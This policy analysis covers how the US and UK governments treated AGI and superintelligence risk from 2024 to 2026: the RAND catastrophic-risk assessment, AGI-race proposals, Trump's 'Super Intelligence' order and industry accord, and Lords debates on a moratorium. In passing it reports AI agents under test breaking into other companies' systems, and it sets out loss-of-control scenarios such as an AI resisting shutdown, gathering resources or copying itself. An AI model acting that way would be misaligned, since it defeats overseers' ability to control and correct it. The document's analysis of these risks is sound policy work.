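The RAND assessment resulted from the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which Congress passed in December 2022 as part of a larger defence act. The law defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. It defines global catastrophic risk more broadly, to cover events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale".

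Congress instructed the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to coordinate an assessment. They had to involve senior people from across the government, including the offices of the national security adviser, the Secretary of Energy and the head of NASA. The law's examples of threats are severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden changes to the climate, and dangers from "emerging technologies", with no mention of AI.

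The Department of Homeland Security turned to a research centre that RAND runs for it. According to RAND (2024), the law that created the department allows it to set up such centres for independent analysis. The centre's annual report includes a notice that its contents do not necessarily reflect the department's opinion or policy.

The resulting *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Van Abel, Yonekura and colleagues, 2024) looks ahead thirty years. It covers the five hazards named in the law and adds AI, in effect to represent emerging technologies.

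The researchers assessed each hazard separately, then compared the trends. For AI, they asked how quickly the technology would improve, what harm it could do, how the risk would change over the next decade, and what people had done or could do to manage it. They concluded that global catastrophic risk as a whole had been rising in recent years and would probably keep rising in the coming decade. They expected the risk from asteroids, comets and supervolcanoes to stay level or fall, so the increase has to come from the hazards that people cause or can make worse, namely nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI.

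### Why AI is hard to put on the same scale

This comparison is only as reliable as the evidence for each hazard, which varies enormously. The table lists the usual starting points for an estimate.

| Hazard | What an estimate can start from |
|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets | Craters of known age, and telescope surveys of objects that cross Earth's path |
| Supervolcanoes | Datable layers of ash and rock from past eruptions |
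| Severe pandemics | Centuries of outbreaks, including the influenza of 1918 |
| Sudden climate change | Temperature records, traces of past climates, physical models |
| Nuclear war | Two bombs used in 1945, known arsenals, a number of near misses |
| AI | Experiments on existing systems, and theory about systems that nobody has built |

Humanity's long survival is evidence about the risk of extinction from natural hazards. If the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes is p, the chance of surviving n years is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives p of about 3/n, and any larger p would make such a long survival very surprising. Our species has existed for at least 200,000 years, so p is probably below 1 in 67,000 a year, or about 1 in 2,200 over thirty years. This bound gives officials a starting point, but it is imperfect because nobody would be around to calculate it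 if the species had died out.

The same calculation is useless for AI. GPT-4 had been on the market for about a year and a half when the assessment came out, so dividing 3 by 1.5 gives a limit of two catastrophes a year. The systems that might threaten civilisation would also differ from GPT-4 in the ways that matter for the risk.

Unlike an asteroid, AI also overlaps with the other hazards. In the chapter on AI, the researchers considered how it might disrupt the systems that governments and economies depend on, and they considered "global human disempowerment", the closest they came to loss of control. They also considered how AI might contribute to nuclear war, pandemics and environmental damage, so an official who adds the chances of each hazard together will count some disasters twice. Suppose that the chance of a severe pandemic is 6 per cent and the chance of an AI catastrophe is 3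 per cent, and that 2 points of each figure stand for the same event, a pandemic that somebody starts with AI's help. The chance of at least one disaster is then 7 per cent, not 9.

AI could still be at least as dangerous as a supervolcano, because a wide range of uncertainty can include very high values. A planner who ignores a hazard because the data on it are poor is in effect treating its probability as zero.

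The timetable is a more practical problem. The law required a first report by December 2023 and another every ten years. The public version appeared in late October 2024, so the next is due in the 2030s. A ten-year interval is sensible for supervolcanoes, but AI could change so much in that time that consecutive reports would cover almost unrelated technologies. The Gladstone report, also from 2024, called for emergency measures within one to three years.

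Legislators also focused mainly on what happens after a disaster. *Senate Report 117-254*, on an earlier version of the bill, describes a plan for relief after catastrophic incidents, partnerships with allied countries to supply goods, and a national exercise led by FEMA to test the arrangements. Such a plan would help after an eruption or a cyberattack in which criminals used AI. It is much less clear what relief would look like after a permanent loss of control, because the plan assumes the government is still in charge.

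### A Manhattan Project for AGI

On 19 November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, published its annual report with 32 recommendations. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the first was that Congress should fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI.

The commissioners defined AGI as systems that match or exceed people across all cognitive domains, then added that such systems would outdo "the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that equals a competent person in every field meets the first condition, but only something close to superintelligence meets the second. A project manager would need to know which of the two Congress was paying for. The commissioners stressed partnership with private companies but set out no specific plan for investment.

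They based their case on China, which they described as "neck and neck" with the United States in critical technologies, with the leader varying from one technology to another. Snider (2024), in *The New Cold War*, summarised their view as being that China was catching up in AI. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the head of the software company Palantir, argued that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change have often shifted the balance of power.

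Critics immediately objected that this was very little evidence of a race. Improvements in China's AI showed its ability, but to show that China was racing for AGI, the commissioners also needed evidence of intention, such as a state programme with that goal and a budget to match. A country can build excellent AI for factories and surveillance without trying to surpass every human mind. Helberg's historical point is also about being the first to exploit a technology, which a country can do without having invented it.

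How much this gap matters depends on the costs. Let q be the probability that China will race for AGI whatever the United States does, w the amount by which an American programme would reduce China's chance of winning, L the loss if China wins, and K the full cost of the programme, including any extra danger of an accident. If keeping ahead of China is the only motive, the programme is worthwhile when

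q × w × L > K.

With invented values of w = 0.3, L = 100 and K = 5, the programme is worthwhile only if q is above one in six. The case for it therefore depends on q, for which the commissioners offered the least evidence. They could reply that L is so large that even a small q is enough, which is a serious argument for hedging. However, a public race might persuade China to start one, and K would grow if both countries then took less care over safety.

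The commission's own analogy to the Manhattan Project illustrates the danger. Scientists pressed for an American bomb because they reasonably feared a German one. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was not close to building a bomb, but the Manhattan Project continued. Its scientists also knew by December 1942 that they could sustain a nuclear chain reaction, whereas in 2024 there was no agreed method for building AGI.

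Eight months before the commission's report, Gladstone had also compared AGI with nuclear weapons but drawn nearly the opposite lesson. It listed an AGI arms race among the dangers to avoid and considered competition between American companies already too intense. Gladstone and the commission agreed that AGI might arrive soon enough to matter to the government of the day, but disagreed mainly about whether it was more dangerous to lose the race or to take part in it.

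### The three documents compared

| | Gladstone's action plan | RAND's assessment | The commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it | Three people at a private firm, under a State Department contract | Researchers at a centre that RAND runs for Homeland Security | A bipartisan commission that advises Congress |
| Main evidence on AI | Over 200 conversations, theory, an informal poll of 5 to 10 people | An analysis of how AI could cause or worsen several kinds of disaster | China's progress in AI and related technologies |
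| Whose views it gives | The authors', by an explicit disclaimer | The researchers', as independent analysis | The commission's, not those of Congress |
| Official response by the end of 2024 | The State Department distanced itself, and Congress passed no limit on training | Publication, with a legal duty to report again every ten years | Congress funded no such programme |

The commission had the highest standing of the three but offered the weakest support for its main claim about AGI. Gladstone had no official standing but had spoken to far more people who worked on the technology.

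The government's inaction does not show whether officials accepted the arguments. They may have thought the Gladstone plan was wrong, or right but politically impossible. They may also have agreed that the risk was serious but thought it belonged to another department, a response the Harris brothers encountered in 2021.

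## The United States in 2025 and 2026

By the end of 2024, the US government had neither limited the training of powerful AI nor raced for AGI, though outside advisers had urged it to do both. A year later, Congress ordered senior Pentagon officials to study AGI and report by a fixed date. In September 2026, President Donald Trump made "Super Intelligence" the executive branch's name for all artificial intelligence. Federal agencies have since used the term freely, nearly always for systems that are not superintelligent.

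### The AI Futures Steering Committee

On 31 July 2025 Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, introduced a bill to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" in the Defense Department. The U.S. Senate (2025) referred it to the Committee on Armed Services. Many bills get no further, but members can also put their proposals into the annual defence authorisation act, which Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold described in a legal commentary as one of the few bills Congress has to pass every year. House and Senate negotiators included the committee, renamed the "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee", in the compromise version they unveiled on 7 December, as DefenseScoop reported in *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025). The act became law on 18 December.

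The committee's new name is vaguer, but its work still includes AGI. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the officials must write the department's policy for evaluating and governing advanced AI and AGI, and for reducing the risks. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, also lists duties to assess where the technology is heading and what adversaries are doing with it. Congress wanted the committee to be set up by 1 April 2026, meet every quarter, and report by 31 January 2027. That allows three or four meetings before the report is due, so the report's quality will depend heavily on the staff who draft it.

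Congress had mentioned superhuman machines once before, in the nanotechnology act of 2003. The 2025 law is more demanding because it assigns the work to a particular group and sets a deadline. Both laws cover the subject under a neighbouring field. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists AI as one of five parts of a title on cyberspace.

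Congress ordered only a study of the question and did not find that AGI was near. The committee's remit is military. Generals can work out how the armed forces should use AGI, or what to do if an adversary gets it first, but they can't order a private company to stop a training run. That power would have to belong to a civilian agency, and the 2025 act did not create one.

### Executive Order 14434

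Trump proposed the new name in a speech to the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September 2026. He said the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control for superintelligence", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. Croxton (2026) noted in *'Super Intelligence'* that the president was rebranding AI with a term that experts already used for something else.

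He signed the order a week after his speech, under the title *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026). The full text appears in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. Trump's reasoning in it has three steps:

1. Today's AI far exceeds what people envisioned when they coined the term "artificial intelligence" seventy years ago.
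2. The best systems do more than imitate or automate parts of human intelligence, because they amplify human ingenuity in nearly every field.
3. Federal terminology should reflect these capabilities, and "Super Intelligence" does so better.

The first step is doubtful. In 1965, when the field's name was nine years old, I. J. Good described machines that would far surpass humans in every intellectual activity, and nobody has built one yet. The second step is more plausible, but it is a weak reason for choosing this name. People don't consider telescopes intelligent, even though they also amplify human ability and let people do what was previously impossible.

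Trump argued publicly that the new name "sounds much better". The newspaper reported that the change was meant to improve the public's increasingly negative view of AI. It also mentioned a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71 per cent of respondents preferred stricter guardrails and 73 per cent would oppose a new data centre in their community.

The order requires agencies to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy papers, as far as the law permits. Statutes keep the old term, and agencies need not change existing contracts or regulations. Until Congress or the president decides otherwise, the order's third section gives SI the same meaning as "artificial intelligence" in the chapter of the U.S. Code on the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* gives the first sentence of that definition,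 which describes a machine-based system that can, for objectives that people have defined, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence a real or virtual environment. Under the statute, these systems also perceive their environment, build models from what they perceive and use those models to form options.

A federal paper about "Super Intelligence" may be about software as simple as a spam filter, because a spam filter that learns from examples easily meets the definition. A person gives it the objective of keeping junk out of an inbox, which is a virtual environment. The filter reads messages, builds a statistical model of junk, and uses the model to decide which folder each new message goes into.

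The definition may also fit real superintelligence rather badly. It refers to objectives that people have defined, while much of the worry about loss of control concerns a machine that pursues objectives nobody meant to give it. A lawyer could reply that such a machine still counts because it *can* work towards human objectives, even if it does not always do so. That is probably the better reading, but it takes an argument to apply the borrowed definition to the machine Good had in mind, while the definition certainly covers the filter.

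### Reading federal documents after the order

The sentences in this table are invented, but an official could write any of them.

| Sentence | Meaning in ordinary usage | Meaning under the order |
|---|---|---|
| "This office uses SI to sort its mail." | The office has a machine that outthinks people at almost everything. | The office has a spam filter. |
| "America leads the world in SI." | Americans have built such a machine, or are closest to it. | American companies make the best AI. |
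| "We tested the SI and found it safe." | Someone claims to have solved a problem that researchers have worried about for decades. | A product passed its tests. |
| "Congress should ban SI." | Nobody may build a machine that surpasses people. | Nobody may use chatbots, route planners or spam filters. |

On 13 November the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office, and its head, Cameron Stanley, spoke of harnessing "the full power of sovereign Super Intelligence". According to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*, the office's programmes and contracts continued as before. The Navy has asked for "Super Intelligence" concepts for arranging the systems inside a submarine. One of the government's clearest explanations of Super Intelligence (SI) came in October, when the Marine Corps told its personnel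 that SI covers the same technologies as the old term and that the rules on security, privacy and responsible use stay the same.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops the government's voluntary standards for AI, has also posted a notice that it is updating its communications to use the new term.

The change of label makes the official record harder to search. In federal documents from before September 2026, "superintelligence" almost always means a hypothetical machine. A yearly count of the word will therefore show a sudden surge that mostly reflects the new label, not greater official interest. Spelling helps a little, since researchers usually write the term as one word and the order uses two, but the two versions sound the same in speech. Kratsios told the Security Council that his government had clarified how existing law applies to "harmful uses of superintelligence".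 He must have meant present-day AI, because superintelligence in the earlier sense does not exist.

The new usage also leaves officials without the obvious term for machines beyond the human level. "Artificial general intelligence" seems unaffected, because the order names only "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". A Pentagon official may therefore have to write that SI might one day become AGI, which reverses the usual sequence.

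The order also gave Kratsios 60 days, until 28 November, to send the president draft legislation defining SI by the capabilities in Trump's opening section. He had to say whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the existing one. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in its briefing *What's In A Name?* (2026) that only Congress can change the statute and that nothing in the order requires the draft to be published. No public version was known at the start of December, so Kratsios may have met the deadline privately or missed it.

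The choice of definition matters more than the label. If Congress wrote a narrower definition into existing laws, rules that now cover ordinary systems could stop applying to them, while a broader one would extend those rules to new products. Neither would necessarily identify superintelligence. Trump's opening section is about amplifying people's creativity, which a useful assistant could do without exceeding its user at anything.

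The order binds only the executive branch, but Trump has gone further in public. On 8 October he posted that the White House considers anyone who uses the old term to be "THE ENEMY". On 28 November he claimed that Paul Atkins, chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, would soon make the new term mandatory. According to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat*, he did not explain for whom or how. Billy Binion, a reporter for the magazine *Reason*, saw little difference between this and the language policing that conservatives criticise in progressives. Adam Kinzinger, a former Republican congressman, said he would disregard anyone who endorsed the new term.

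### The accord and the Force

On the day he signed the order, Trump also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. It is voluntary. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models is supposed to have four layers of protection:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and that stop them from hacking systems "in unintended ways".
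2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether someone fixes the problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same things independently.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives all the reports.

The first layer comes closest to addressing superintelligence, because a company that watches for unintended behaviour during training might catch early signs of loss of control. The accord was also a response to recent reports by OpenAI and Anthropic that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems.

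All four layers, however, leave the final decision to the company. If the board committee reads an alarming audit and decides to carry on, the accord gives no government official the power to overrule it. Arnold & Porter pointed out that regulators could still treat a broken public commitment as deceptive, that customers could write the four layers into contracts, and that courts might eventually use them as a standard of reasonable care. The signatories wrote that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

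On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Trump also named three other leaders: Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, who runs research and engineering at the Pentagon; and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reported that Vance and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, would also be members. The group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

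The force's main task, in Trump's words, is "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. It will also handle the government's contacts with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and the companies themselves.

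The Force must report within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027, on the risks and opportunities of AI and how the federal government should address them. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026), drawing on Reuters, added that the Force would review how companies report hacks and other incidents, and how the government could use its existing powers to respond better. A review limited to existing powers can improve incident reporting, but it is unlikely to recommend a licensing agency of the kind that Gladstone AI proposed to the State Department in 2024.

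Clayton, a corporate lawyer by training, chaired the SEC in Trump's first term and was later a federal prosecutor in New York. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* noted that he is neither an AI researcher nor a technology executive. His years supervising companies that pay for their own audits are relevant to the accord, but less so to judging how capable the next generation of machines will be, for which he will have to rely on other people.

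The Justice Department set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force in a memorandum of 13 October and announced it on 5 November. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the task force coordinates criminal and civil cases that involve AI, recommends enforcement priorities and advises on legislation that would promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". It targets foreign states, criminal organisations, and people or companies that use AI for fraud and other crimes. This covers what Gladstone called weaponisation but leaves out most loss-of-control risks, because a prosecution requires a defendant.

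In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which treats AI as a strategic asset and a new means of attack. The order directs agencies to strengthen the government's computer systems rather than to keep AI under human control. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the Congressional Research Service, explains the order.

### The case for being first

Clayton told *The Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high," which is the administration's main argument. Trump had made a similar argument to the United Nations, saying that whoever wins superintelligence wins. Of the three official attitudes to the subject, this is the one that treats AI as a prize.

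The argument is incomplete because racing carries a risk too. Let g be the amount by which racing raises the chance of being first, and S the loss if a rival is first. Let h be the amount by which haste raises the chance of losing control of a machine, and D the loss if that happens. Racing is worthwhile if

g × S > h × D.

With invented figures of g = 0.3, S = 100 and D = 1,000, the left side is 30, and racing is worthwhile only if haste adds less than 3 percentage points to the chance of losing control. Clayton can therefore be right that the risk of coming second is high and still be wrong about what to do. His case is strong for ordinary commercial AI, where D is small, but much weaker for superintelligence as researchers use the word, and he would need some estimate of h to apply it there. The administration calls both kinds of machine SI, which makes it easy to apply a conclusion about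 one to the other without noticing.

Kupor made a more specific argument in a television interview on 12 October, which MeriTalk reported in *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He said there is "no magical kill switch" by which an American slowdown would stop adversaries from advancing the technology. This is correct, and it is a serious objection to any plan in which the United States stops, but a weaker one to a short pause. If China is nine months behind and both countries move at the same speed, a three-month American pause leaves a lead of six months. Trump told the United Nations that the United States leads "by a lot", and the larger the lead, the smaller the share of it that a pause would give up. Kupor could fairly answer that nobody can measure the lead to within three months, and that officials who start a pause may find it hard to end.

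Kupor also treated the rivals' speed as fixed, although the government has some influence over it. Legislators of both parties want stricter controls on advanced chip sales to China, and the United States agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI with China. Neither is certain to work, but someone who thinks the United States can't slow down because of its rivals has a strong reason to want both.

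Kupor was stricter about the companies than the voluntary accord might suggest. He said industry "bears a lot of responsibility" for releasing safe products, but that the government would not "sit around and wait" for companies to report that they had done their work. He suggested that outside auditors could report to company boards while officials could still verify compliance and take enforcement action. He also pointed to existing product liability laws.

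Liability gives a company an incentive to prevent damage only up to the company's own value. If a firm worth $500 billion runs a 1 per cent risk of causing $20 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $200 billion, but the most the firm can expect to pay is 1 per cent of its own value, or $5 billion. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives its managers a fortieth of the incentive they ought to have. The law works far better for a faulty product that injures a few hundred customers, because the firm can pay for all of the harm. Liability also depends on a court still functioning after the damage, which is usually a safe assumption but may not be in the scenario that most worries people.

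Trump has been more dismissive than either official. At the United Nations he mocked predictions that AI could "kill us all", and he has repeatedly called the warnings a hoax. He did say that the government would monitor the technology and use existing law when necessary. A 2016 White House report took a similar line, but it set out its evidence, including some that did not support its position. Trump offered no comparable reasons, even though the technology had improved much faster over the following ten years than the White House had expected.

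### Objections from companies and Congress

Some of the people Trump contradicted run the companies that signed his accord. Dario Amodei, whose 2016 paper on AI accidents gave the Obama White House its best example, now heads Anthropic. In September 2026 he wrote about the danger of losing control of AI and called on companies to pace the development of new models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed the call. Trump said "negative forces" were raising such concerns.

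Altman and Amodei know these systems better than any official does, and a slower pace would cost their companies money, which makes their warnings more credible. But they also have an interest in a coordinated slowdown, which would suit firms that are already ahead. Kupor declined to guess at their motives, but said that a company that believes it is releasing a harmful product it cannot control should take its legal responsibilities seriously. That is a good reply to a firm about to release such a product, but Amodei was concerned about what the whole industry would build next.

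Critics of the administration's approach will have more power in Congress from January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and the White House's ties to them. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next speaker, had not ruled out a special House panel on AI, although some incoming chairs were lobbying against it to protect their committees' jurisdiction.

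A ban would be the most direct official challenge to superintelligence. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), another law firm's briefing, found emerging bipartisan support for proposals ranging from compulsory kill switches to bans on superintelligence. A kill switch is presumably a way to turn off a particular model, so Kupor's argument about adversaries does not apply to it. An American company benefits from being able to stop its own model whatever China does. A ban is harder to defend against his argument unless other countries adopt it too.

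Less drastic bills would require frontier developers to follow a framework for managing risk. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, introduced one in June 2026. In 2025 Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, senators from opposite parties, introduced a bill for the government to evaluate advanced AI. Trump can veto any bill the new Congress passes, and the law firm thought divided government made the scope and timing of legislation uncertain.

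In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. The question combined two subjects, and local complaints about electricity and water may account for much of the result, so the poll is weak evidence that Americans want their representatives to deal with superintelligence.

### What the new texts assess

In Executive Order 14434, Trump asserted that a new era had begun and defined the order's central term in a way that covers software from the 1990s. The order does not assess the superintelligence scenario, since it does not identify the machines in question, consider how they might arise, or judge how likely or dangerous that would be. Although the order is binding, it contains less about superintelligence than the advisory reports of 2016 and 2017.

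The companies and the president came closer in the accord, which accepted that a frontier model may do things its makers did not intend. They agreed on who should look for such behaviour but left open how serious it might become. The Justice Department's memorandum is about crime.

The Pentagon's steering committee must report on 31 January 2027, and the Super Intelligence Force around 1 February. Only the committee is legally required to address AGI. A competent study of where AI is heading would also have to cover what comes after AGI, although the committee may confine itself to military uses. The Force has a wider remit and more senior members, but its subject now ranges from submarine design to spam. That is broad enough for Clayton to spend the whole 120 days on hacking incidents and data centres' electricity bills, both of which are already on the agenda.

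## The United Kingdom in 2025 and 2026

In the first weeks of 2026, British ministers told the House of Lords that experts disagreed about superintelligence, and they declined to support a moratorium on it. By the end of November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, was warning MPs that AI might improve faster than people could learn to control it. The measures he announced did not include a law on how companies develop the most capable models.

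### The MI5 warning

Sir Ken McCallum, the head of the domestic security service MI5, gives a public speech each year on threats to the country. His October 2025 speech, *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025*, described near-record volumes of terrorism investigations and fast-rising threats from other states. It also warned of "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". McCallum said he was not "forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios", but thought it would be reckless to ignore the possibility. The Independent (2025) reported that British spies had begun work on the problem.

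McCallum spoke as the serving head of MI5, so his warning carries more official weight than a commissioned study. But he was describing what his staff had to look into, and security services investigate many plots that come to nothing. The speech shows that MI5 thought the risk worth some of its analysts' time, but does not indicate how likely the agency thought it was.

Earlier in 2025, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote to Parliament that people had to consider risks from AI models themselves as well as from criminals who misuse them. He cited an international scientific report led by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, and admitted that nobody yet knew the full extent of these risks.

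The AI Security Institute, a research organisation that the government set up in 2023 inside its science and technology department, is responsible for finding this out. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* includes tests of whether models can carry out simplified pieces of AI research and whether they can copy themselves from one computer to another. Doing AI research is part of recursive self-improvement, and a system that could copy itself would be hard to switch off because its operators would have to find every copy.

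Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, welcomed the study for putting "evidence, not speculation" at the centre of the debate, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The two are hard to separate completely, because tests show what existing systems can do, and any statement about the systems of 2030 has to go beyond them. In December 2025 the AI Security Institute itself wrote that, in a worst case, unintended behaviour by advanced AI could lead to a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control".

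### What the peers feared

On 8 January 2026 Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, quoted McCallum in a question to the government. Fairfax, who had help from the campaign group ControlAI, asked ministers to recognise superintelligence publicly as an extinction threat, prevent anyone from developing it in Britain, and seek an international agreement to prohibit it. He thought there might be only five years left to act, and Baroness Cass, a crossbencher, feared there was less time than that (Hansard, 2026).

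Such debates end without a vote. They commit neither the House nor the government to anything, but they do oblige a minister to reply.

In a second debate, on 29 January, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Strasburger described two ways in which people might lose control of AI. One is an intelligence explosion too fast for anyone to intervene. The other is a system that gathers resources and resists shutdown because this helps it reach its goals, an argument the Gladstone report had made in 2024. The second route doesn't require an intelligence explosion, and a system of fairly modest ability might attempt it. The two also reinforce each other, because a system that resists shutdown is more likely to succeed if it is improving quickly.

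Baroness Kidron, another crossbencher, was more worried about dependence. That week the Ministry of Defence had awarded the American company Palantir a £240 million contract to support "critical operational decision-making". She argued that a state which cannot inspect, audit or leave the systems that shape its decisions has already given up control, however clever the software is. She thought AI would escape control because people had designed systems in which nobody was responsible or able to step in.

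She presented this dependence as the real danger, rather than a sudden leap in ability. Both could be dangers, though, and dependence would make Strasburger's cases worse, because a department that can't change its supplier will also find it hard to switch off a system that starts to misbehave.

Baroness Bennett of the Green Party was more sceptical. She thought AGI was heavily hyped, and noted that a growing number of experts doubted language models would ever reach it without some kind of physical body. Her own concern was resilience. Tens of thousands of Berlin households had just lost electricity, many for days, and a council that relied on AI to predict floods would be in trouble if a storm or a saboteur cut the power.

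### Ministers' answers

Peers questioned the government about superintelligence repeatedly in less than a month. The table gives three of the exchanges.

| Date | Question | Minister's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 8 January | How will the government keep advanced AI safe and controllable, given the MI5 warning? | Lord Leong said that some experts thought AGI possible by 2030 but nobody could be sure. He wanted most AI regulated at the point of use. |
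| 29 January | Does it plan to propose an international moratorium on superintelligent AI? | Baroness Lloyd described testing, research and work with other countries. She offered no moratorium and would not speculate about legislation. |
| 3 February | When does it expect superintelligence, and with what effect on Britain? | Lord Leong said that some experts thought AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, which would significantly affect the economy and national security. |

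Regulation at the point of use means that a field's existing regulator also oversees AI in that field. The medicines regulator covers AI in hospitals, and the financial regulator covers AI in banks. The government took the same position on 26 January, when Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked about superintelligent AI. According to Westminster Brief, the minister answered that existing regulators would deal with AI, informed by the AI Security Institute's findings.

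Regulating the use of AI works well when a bank uses a program to decide who gets a loan, because the regulator can examine the decisions and order the bank to stop. The Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones interrupted Leong on 8 January to ask whether the policy gave "a free pass to general AI developers". Three weeks later he objected more directly: "You cannot regulate the use of something more intelligent than the regulator".

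A simpler objection is that a company can lose control of a model during training or testing, when it has no customers and sector regulators therefore have no use of it to inspect. This can happen even if the model isn't cleverer than people. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that American companies were testing broke into other organisations' computer systems.

Leong replied to Clement-Jones that AI has several layers, including infrastructure, data and models, and that the government was still consulting on which to regulate. He also doubted that one bill could cover everything. These are sensible reasons for drafting a law carefully, but weaker reasons for having no draft a year and a half after the government promised binding rules on the most powerful models.

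### A moratorium

Hunt, a peer from the governing Labour Party, opened the debate of 29 January. According to Hansard (2026), he argued that companies were racing towards superintelligence because each saw its competitors doing the same, so no single company could risk stopping. He thought governments were better placed to agree, since no country gains from losing control of its own power stations or weapons. He pointed to the nuclear treaty of the 1980s and the Chemical Weapons Convention as proof that rivals can reach agreements in bad times.

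Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said at Davos the week before that he would support a pause if every other company and country joined in. This committed him to very little, since nobody expected his condition to be met. But a treaty is supposed to meet that condition, so his promise is some evidence that not every company would fight one.

The precedents are less encouraging than they first appear. Chemists knew what nerve gas was before diplomats banned it, and inspectors can test for it, whereas nobody knows which training run will produce a superintelligence. A treaty would have to limit something inspectors can measure, such as computing power, without any certainty that the limit was in the right place.

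Clement-Jones preferred the example of the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, and said that every country had signed it within two years. The treaty did take effect in 1989, but it took until 2009 for every country to join. Industry could also develop substitutes for the gases it gave up, but a country that gave up superintelligence would have no obvious substitute, except perhaps many narrower AI systems.

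Lord Patel, who thought moratoriums would not work, gave protein folding as an example of the benefits at stake. Biologists had struggled for fifty years to predict the shape a protein folds into, and DeepMind's program AlphaFold solved much of the problem. But Lord Tarassenko had told the House minutes earlier that AlphaFold is narrow AI, superhuman at one task and useless at others. A ban on general superintelligence would not cover AlphaFold. To show that a ban would sacrifice benefits, its opponents need an example of one that only a general superintelligence could deliver.

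Tarassenko placed narrow and general AI systems on a five-level scale devised at Google DeepMind. At the first level, a machine is about as capable as an unskilled person, and at the fifth it outperforms everyone. AlphaFold had reached level five in its own field, but he thought general AI was still at level one in January 2026. He expected the next generation of models to reach level two and wanted the government to consult on rules for that step, which was nearer and easier to define than the higher levels. He added that the Institute should perhaps have a legal right to examine models, because it could test them only if the companies agreed.

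He nonetheless considered a moratorium unenforceable after talking to colleagues at the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, thought a moratorium was "highly desirable" but impossible in the short term, because she expected President Trump to obstruct it. She wanted British researchers to tell the government what they were working on, and wanted companies to report how they used AI and submit to audits.

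Lord Markham, speaking for the Conservatives, argued most forcefully against stopping development. He said North Korea had built nuclear weapons even though they need huge plants that satellites can see, and he thought superintelligent AI would take far fewer resources and be much easier to hide. He argued that if whoever develops it first takes everything, a country that stops while its enemies continue makes the worst possible choice.

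Markham was attacking a one-sided moratorium, which Hunt had not proposed. Markham could fairly reply that an international moratorium becomes one-sided as soon as somebody cheats, so the question is whether others would notice in time. Three weeks earlier, Lord Goldsmith had pointed out to the Lords that the most advanced AI depends on chips made with a very small supply of specialised machines, and that companies install those chips in enormous data centres. Anyone training a leading model in secret would therefore have to obtain the chips without their makers noticing and then conceal a building the size of a factory.

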